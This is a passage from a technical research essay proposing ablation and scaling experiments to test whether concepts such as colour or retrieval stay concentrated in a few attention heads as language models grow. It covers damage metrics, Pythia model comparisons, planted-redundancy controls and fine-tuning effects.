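A group can also serve several tasks. In Qwen2.5-7B, heads 21 to 27 of layer 0 share keys and values, and the lists include L0H23 for code, L0H24 for rhyming, and L0H25 for both rhyming and mathematics. Removing the key-value head they share would probably harm all three capabilities, even if some of its query heads were specific to one. Ablating the three arithmetic heads in Llama 3.2 1B separately and then together would help show whether they duplicate one another.

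## Scaling experiments that would test head-level localization

Suppose 8 of the 1,024 heads in a 7-billion-parameter model carry the concept of colour, and researchers then look for colour heads in a model with 8,192 heads. In this hypothetical case, they might find 8 if the number of colour heads stays the same, or 64 if the proportion does.

| Hypothesis | Colour heads in the larger model | Share of all heads |
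|---|---|---|
| Constant number | 8 | 0.1% |
| Constant share | 64 | 0.8% |
| Growing diffusion | More than 64 | More than 0.8% |

A count between 8 and 64 would mean that the larger model uses more heads for colour but a smaller share of them. If k is the number of heads that carry the concept and N is the total, a single exponent covers all these cases:

k = 8 · (N / 1,024)^β

The exponent β is 0 if the concept occupies a constant number of heads as models grow, 1 if it occupies a constant share of them, and above 1 if it spreads over a growing share. At β = 0.5, k would be about 23. A negative β would mean that larger models concentrate the concept in fewer heads.

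A constant number of heads and a constant share of heads differ by a factor of eight here, so a measurement off by a factor of two could still distinguish them. Distinguishing a constant share from slight diffusion would take much more precision. The exponent describes only concentration, so every experiment also has to measure selectivity.

### Defining the count

To count the heads that "carry" a concept, researchers need a rule for when to stop removing them. Take the prompts "The colour of a ripe banana is" and "The colour of a ripe tomato is". Let m be the lead of "yellow" over "red", in logits, on the banana prompt, and m′ the same quantity on the tomato prompt, where it should be negative. Now run the banana prompt again, but give the heads in a set S the outputs they had on the tomato prompt. If the lead is now m_S, then

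damage(S) = (m − m_S) / (m − m′)

The damage is 0 if the heads make no difference and 1 if the model answers as though it had read about a tomato. This scale corrects for the different leads that models of different sizes start with. *HydraHead* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which redesigns a language model around the functions of its heads, uses the same scale for single heads.

The count is then the size of the smallest set of heads with a damage of at least 0.5, and the share is the count divided by N. Nobody can test every set, so researchers rank the heads and remove them in that order. This method can overestimate the count but never underestimate it. If the ranking is worse in large models, the concept will look more diffuse there even if it is not.

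Every model in the comparison must handle the concept well, which rules out many standard benchmarks. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci et al., 2025) found that models with 14 to 410 million parameters did no better than chance on four of the eight multiple-choice tests it used. Simple questions about colours, months or animals are safer, as long as every model prefers the right answer on both versions of each prompt. Keeping only such prompts favours easy ones, so researchers should also report results for all the prompts that each model can answer.

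To measure specificity, researchers would calculate the average damage that disabling the same heads does to other concepts and subtract it from the damage to colour. The other concepts should match colour in frequency, answer format and initial lead. Otherwise, a head needed for any one-word answer could be mistaken for a colour head.

Researchers should use one set of objects and sentences to choose the heads and another to test them. If heads chosen using bananas and tomatoes also matter for snow and grass, they probably handle colour and not just fruit.

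### Checking that the count is stable

A count of heads means little if different prompts would change it. Tan and colleagues tested a 1.7-billion-parameter model on retrieving an item hidden in a long text. A ranking of heads from six prompts correlated at about 0.92 with a ranking from 32. The type of prompt mattered more than the number. The important heads overlapped most between tests where the hidden item was a number, and least when it was a long random identifier. Several datasets per concept are therefore more useful than many prompts of one type.

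Comparing training runs is harder, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Head 3 in one run has no special relation to head 3 in another, even if the two runs differ only in their random seed. Researchers can compare how many heads each run needs, which layers those heads are in and how selective they are, but they can't compare the lists of heads by number.

The count should also hold up under more than one type of ablation. Mean and zero ablation would connect the results with earlier studies. It is more important to run the experiment in reverse as well, as Feucht and colleagues did for concept induction heads, by starting from the tomato prompt and restoring the heads' outputs from the banana prompt. *Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains why the two directions find different components. The table applies this argument to two heads that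 feed the same later component.

| How the two heads combine | Remove one from the banana run | Restore one in the tomato run |
|---|---|---|
| Both are necessary | Full loss | No recovery |
| Either is sufficient | No loss | Full recovery |
| Their contributions add up | Half the loss | Half the recovery |

Using both directions therefore finds all three kinds of pair and gives a cheap first estimate of the interaction between the heads.

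Tan and colleagues warn that rounding in bfloat16, a number format common in large models, can give clearly different heads identical scores, and they used a more precise 16-bit format instead. If a concept spreads over more heads in a larger model, each head's effect is smaller and easier to lose to rounding.

### How the search grows with the number of heads

Removing heads one at a time takes one run per head, and each run takes more computation in a larger model. Llama 3.1 405B has about 16 times as many heads as the 8B version and 50 times as many parameters, so testing every head on the same prompts takes about 800 times as much computation.

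Compressed sensing needs far fewer runs, but the number is proportional to k log(N/k), where N is the total number of heads and k is the unknown number of colour heads. Going from 1,024 to 8,192 heads would require 43% more runs if k stays at 8, but eight times as many if k rises to 64. A team that assumes k stays fixed would therefore do too few runs to detect that it had grown in proportion to N. The safe procedure is to keep adding runs until the number of colour heads found stops changing.

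Gradients need even less compute, because one backward pass gives an estimate for every head. But each estimate describes the effect of a small change to one head while all the others work normally, so it can miss heads that other heads can replace. Tan and colleagues did not test whether these estimates are accurate enough for their purpose.

Tan and colleagues reduced the computation by first replacing the outputs of whole layers and then testing single heads only in the layers that mattered. To stop later heads from compensating, they held the outputs of all later attention layers at their normal values. This isolates a head's direct effect, so they needed a further step to find heads that act through other heads.

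Group ablation is necessary when removing single heads does little harm but removing many together does a lot, and the size of the groups is then critical. Suppose any one of eight heads can supply a colour. A removal shows an effect only if it includes all eight. A random half of the model's heads does so about once in 256 attempts, and a random 2% practically never does. Restoration is much more efficient because one of the eight is enough, and a random tenth of the heads includes at least one 57% of the time. Restoration also keeps the model close to normal operation, since every output comes from a real prompt, whereas zeroing half the heads would probably disable the model for unrelated reasons.

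### Planting redundancy as a control

Before applying these measures to real models, researchers should try them on models in which they know how redundant the heads are. They can build such models without any training. Splitting a head into weaker copies leaves the model's output unchanged, and so does adding a head with an output matrix of zeros. This makes it possible to construct each of the rival hypotheses from the same model with 1,024 heads:

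- For a constant number, add 7,168 idle heads.
- For a constant share, replace every head with eight copies, each with an eighth of the original strength.
- For growing diffusion, replace each colour head with 16 copies and every other head with seven, and fill the remaining places with idle heads.

All three models have 8,192 heads and behave identically. A method should count the same number of heads in the model with idle heads as in the original model, eight times as many in the model with equal copies, and sixteen times as many in the third. If it doesn't, its results on real models are not evidence about scale. Accuracy would probably fail this test, and so would any rule that counts only heads above a fixed effect size.

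The effects of copies made this way add up, so they don't test whether the search can find heads that replace each other. To create such heads, researchers could duplicate a head at full strength and fine-tune the model briefly, switching off one of the two at random on every step so that the model learns to work with either. A good search should then show that removing one head has no effect, removing both loses the answer, and restoring either one brings it back.

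A first test needs little compute because a small model such as Pythia-410M would do, although multiplying its heads makes each run slower. The main limitation is that planted copies are tidier than natural redundancy, in which several heads may overlap only partly, so passing this test is only a minimum requirement.

### A ladder of models trained on the same data

The test of scale that takes the least compute uses the Pythia models, which come in ten sizes trained on the same data. Tigges and colleagues used them to compare the heads that perform simple tasks, and researchers could do the same with heads that handle colours, countries or other areas of meaning. The table shows what the public models offer.

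| Pythia model | Layers | Heads per layer | Heads in total | Head width | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 6 | 4 | 24 | 32 | 10 |
| 31M | 6 | 8 | 48 | 32 | 10 |
| 70M | 6 | 8 | 48 | 64 | 10 |
| 160M | 12 | 12 | 144 | 64 | 10 |
| 410M | 24 | 16 | 384 | 64 | 10 |
| 1B | 16 | 8 | 128 | 256 | 1 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 16 | 384 | 128 | 1 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 32 | 1,024 | 80 | 1 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 32 | 1,024 | 128 | 1 |
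| 12B | 36 | 40 | 1,440 | 128 | 1 |

The repeated runs up to 410M come from van der Wal and colleagues, who trained nine more models at each of the five smallest sizes and saved 154 checkpoints from every run. Each run has its own starting weights and order of training texts. The original developers trained one model per size because, as *Pythia* (2023) explains, 25 seeds would have cost about $10 million in computing. A second version of the suite, trained on the same texts with duplicates removed, could give a rough idea of how much results vary at the larger sizes, though any difference would combine chance with the change in data.

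From 70M to 410M, the number of heads grows eightfold. A concept that needs two heads at 70M should still need two at 410M if the number it needs is constant, or 16 if it needs a constant share of the heads. Ten runs at each size, each with a different seed, would show whether the difference in head count between sizes is larger than the variation between seeds.

Several pairs of models also differ in only some aspects of size. The 410M and 1.4B models have the same number of layers and heads, but the 1.4B model's heads are twice as wide. The 31M and 70M models, which both have ten runs, differ in the same way. The residual stream and feed-forward blocks are also wider in the larger model of each pair, so these pairs test overall width rather than head width alone. The 1B model has fewer heads than the 160M model, so its count of colour heads should resemble the 160M's if the count depends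 mainly on the number of available heads, and the 1.4B's if it depends on the total number of parameters.

This experiment needs no training. Removing each of the 1,440 heads of the 12B model in turn, on 500 prompts of 20 tokens, takes about 3.5 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, or about an hour on one graphics processor (GPU) that sustains 100 trillion operations per second. Running it for twelve concepts, with three types of ablation each, would take about a day and a half.

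A β near 0 or 1 across all the model sizes would be good evidence for the corresponding hypothesis in this family, but it would not identify the cause, because depth, width and head count mostly increase together. If β differed between concepts, there would be no general answer to whether heads stay specialised. All the Pythia models use multi-head attention, so the results might not apply to models whose heads share keys and values.

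Chance differences between runs could be large. Van der Wal and colleagues found that two runs of the same size agreed only moderately on individual multiple-choice answers, even when their overall accuracy was similar. Two of the ten 410M runs had spikes in training loss and unusual accuracy, so researchers should report results with and without those two runs. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) has already compared the predictions of five runs at each of the five sizes, but it did not compare their heads.

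Van der Wal and colleagues also describe other sets of repeated runs:

- MultiBERTs consists of 25 runs of BERT at a single size. It allows a test of agreement between seeds but not of scale.
- Karamcheti and colleagues released ten GPT-2 runs, spread over models with 124 and 355 million parameters, with 600 checkpoints each. Researchers could use them to repeat the smaller Pythia comparisons in another family.
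- Madaan and colleagues trained ten models with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 design. These would be ideal for measuring variation in a larger model, but they were not public when van der Wal and colleagues wrote.

### Changing one dimension at a time

To find out which aspect of scaling matters, researchers have to train their own models. In the design below, every model has a residual stream of width 768. Each model differs from the baseline in one respect, except the last, which combines all the changes.

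| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Head width | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 12 | 12 | 64 | 20 billion |
| More heads | 12 | 24 | 64 | 20 billion |
| Wider heads | 12 | 12 | 128 | 20 billion |
| Deeper | 24 | 12 | 64 | 20 billion |
| More data | 12 | 12 | 64 | 40 billion |
| All four | 24 | 24 | 128 | 40 billion |

With five seeds per row, the experiment takes 30 training runs. Training the baseline, which has about 160 million parameters, would take roughly 54 hours on the same GPU. The whole experiment would take a little over 3,000 GPU-hours, which many university groups can afford.

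If doubling the number of heads leaves the number of colour heads unchanged, the additional heads are idle or do something else. If the number of colour heads also doubles and their effects add up, colour has spread over copies or over heads that each do part of the work. If wider heads carry more concepts, removing colour heads should do more damage to other concepts. If the deeper model's extra layers compensate for a lost head, the gap between that head's direct and total effects should grow.

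The effect of data should depend on how common a concept is. Researchers could control the frequency by adding invented categories to the training texts, such as made-up names of fruit that appear once in every 10,000, 100,000 or 1 million tokens. Under Catteau and colleagues' theory, doubling the data should give heads to rarer categories and change common ones little. Even the rarest category would appear 20,000 times in the baseline's training data, so the experiment might need rarer ones to find the threshold.

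The model with all four changes tests whether their separate effects explain their combined effect. For example, if doubling the heads doubles the colour count and no other change affects it, the count should also double in the combined model. If it rises fivefold instead, the changes interact, and experiments that vary one dimension at a time can't predict what happens in a normal large model. Even a clear result would come from models with fewer than 500 million parameters, so it could help researchers choose which comparisons to make at larger sizes but could not replace them.

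### Matched models with and without shared keys and values

Venkatesh's comparison of attention designs also changed the training data and the tokenizer, so a fair test has to hold both constant. Starting from the same baseline, researchers could train one version with 12 key-value heads per layer and another with 4, each shared by three query heads. The second version has fewer parameters, so a third would share keys and values in the same way but use wider feed-forward blocks to match the first version's parameter count. Training all three designs with five seeds each would take about 800 GPU-hours.

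Researchers should count single query heads in all three designs and then count groups. In the model without sharing, they can form artificial groups of three heads from the same layer, so that every removal disables the same number of heads.

If half the damage takes equally many query heads in both kinds of model, but fewer groups in models that share values, then the important heads cluster in the same groups and the concept is no more concentrated. If it also takes fewer query heads in the models that share values, sharing itself concentrates the concept. Clustering is easy to compare with chance, since two random heads in one of these layers belong to the same group 18% of the time. Researchers should also measure specificity, because query heads that read the same values might separate colours from countries less well. A concept could therefore become both more concentrated and less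 specific.

### Post-training as a variable

Developers usually train a model further on instructions and conversations before releasing it, and this training can change which heads matter. Bair and colleagues, for example, tested an instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B. If an experiment compares a small base model with a large instruction-tuned one, differences caused by the further training could look like effects of size.

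Chen and colleagues measured such changes by fine-tuning Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B on simple tasks and repeatedly searching for the components that mattered. Each component is a single weight matrix, and there are four in each head and two in each feed-forward block. The important connections changed even when the researchers fine-tuned on 500 examples that the model already answered correctly. By their measure, attention changed about twice as much as the feed-forward blocks on a copying task, and two to three times as much on two tests of factual knowledge. They describe this as a consistent pattern, but the feed-forward blocks changed slightly more on sentences that require "he" or "she".

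They also asked whether it helps to find the important components first and fine-tune only those. For arithmetic, they allowed between 500 and 4,000 matrices to change. They report the best performance with 3,000 to 3,500, nearly 80% of the components, and note that this is hardly different from training the whole model.

This need not contradict the finding of Bair and colleagues that removing five heads halves a model's score in mathematics, because the two studies measure different things. Chen and colleagues looked for the matrices that are useful to change during training, and a matrix can be useful to change even if the model did not need it for arithmetic before training. The 80% figure is also not evidence that arithmetic is spread over most of the model, because no set size was clearly best. Accuracy on arithmetic stayed between 71% and 76% whatever the size of the set, and randomly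 chosen sets of the same sizes reached 72% to 75%.

The changes during fine-tuning are more relevant to scaling. The simplest precaution is to compare only base models. A better experiment would fine-tune several sizes of one model family in the same way and count the colour heads before and after. The concept might move to other heads while the count stays the same, or it might spread over more heads. If fine-tuning changes the count as much as a step up in size does, earlier comparisons that mixed base and fine-tuned models are weak evidence about the effect of scale.

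The amount of fine-tuning data has to be equal too. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral on the sentences about Mary and John, they ranked the attention connections twice, using different subsets of the data. The two rankings correlated at 0.55 after fine-tuning on 500 examples and at 0.70 after 100,000.

### Retrieval heads and the HydraHead design

For one function, retrieving an item from a long text, researchers already have a count of heads to extrapolate from. Tan and colleagues classified 29 of the 448 heads in Qwen3-1.7B (6.5%) as critical to retrieval and 407 as replaceable. The critical heads were scattered over many layers, usually next to replaceable ones. Removing the most important heads, about 1% of the total, made retrieval fail on most prompts, while removing the same number of random heads did much less harm.

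Tan and colleagues used this ranking to build HydraHead, a version of the model in which the most important quarter of the heads keep ordinary attention. The rest use a recurrent design that requires less computation and compresses earlier text into a memory of fixed size. After further training, HydraHead retrieved single items from texts of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens with 98.7% accuracy, compared with 59.4% when the quarter was chosen at random from the whole model. This is a useful independent check on the ranking because it involves rebuilding and retraining the model instead of relying on ablation alone.

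However, replacing too many of the replaceable heads at once lowers accuracy. When only a tenth of the heads used ordinary attention, enough for all 29 critical heads and about 16 more, accuracy on single items fell to 89.1%, and accuracy on a harder test with several items fell from 38.4% to 18.7%. Tan and colleagues suggest that their importance scores may be incomplete or that the new design may not work well with so few ordinary heads. Redundancy could also explain the drop, since many heads could each be replaceable only while the others remain. The ranking also averaged retrieval with general ability, so the tenth may have left out some of the 29. Differences of a few points may be noise, because the model did better on single items with a tenth of its heads on ordinary attention than with an eighth.

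Tan and colleagues have not tested models with 7 billion parameters or more, and they expect that patterns of specialization may shift with size. Based on their count, a model with 1,024 heads should have 29 critical retrieval heads if the number stays constant as models grow, or about 66 if their share of all heads stays constant.

The definition of a critical head would have to change first. A head counts as critical if replacing its output causes at least 1% of the maximum damage. If the share of critical heads stayed constant, a model with 4,480 heads would have 290 of them. But if those heads contributed equally and their effects were additive, each would cause only about 0.3% of the damage, and the search would report no critical heads. Counting the heads needed to cause half the damage avoids this problem because it adds up small contributions.
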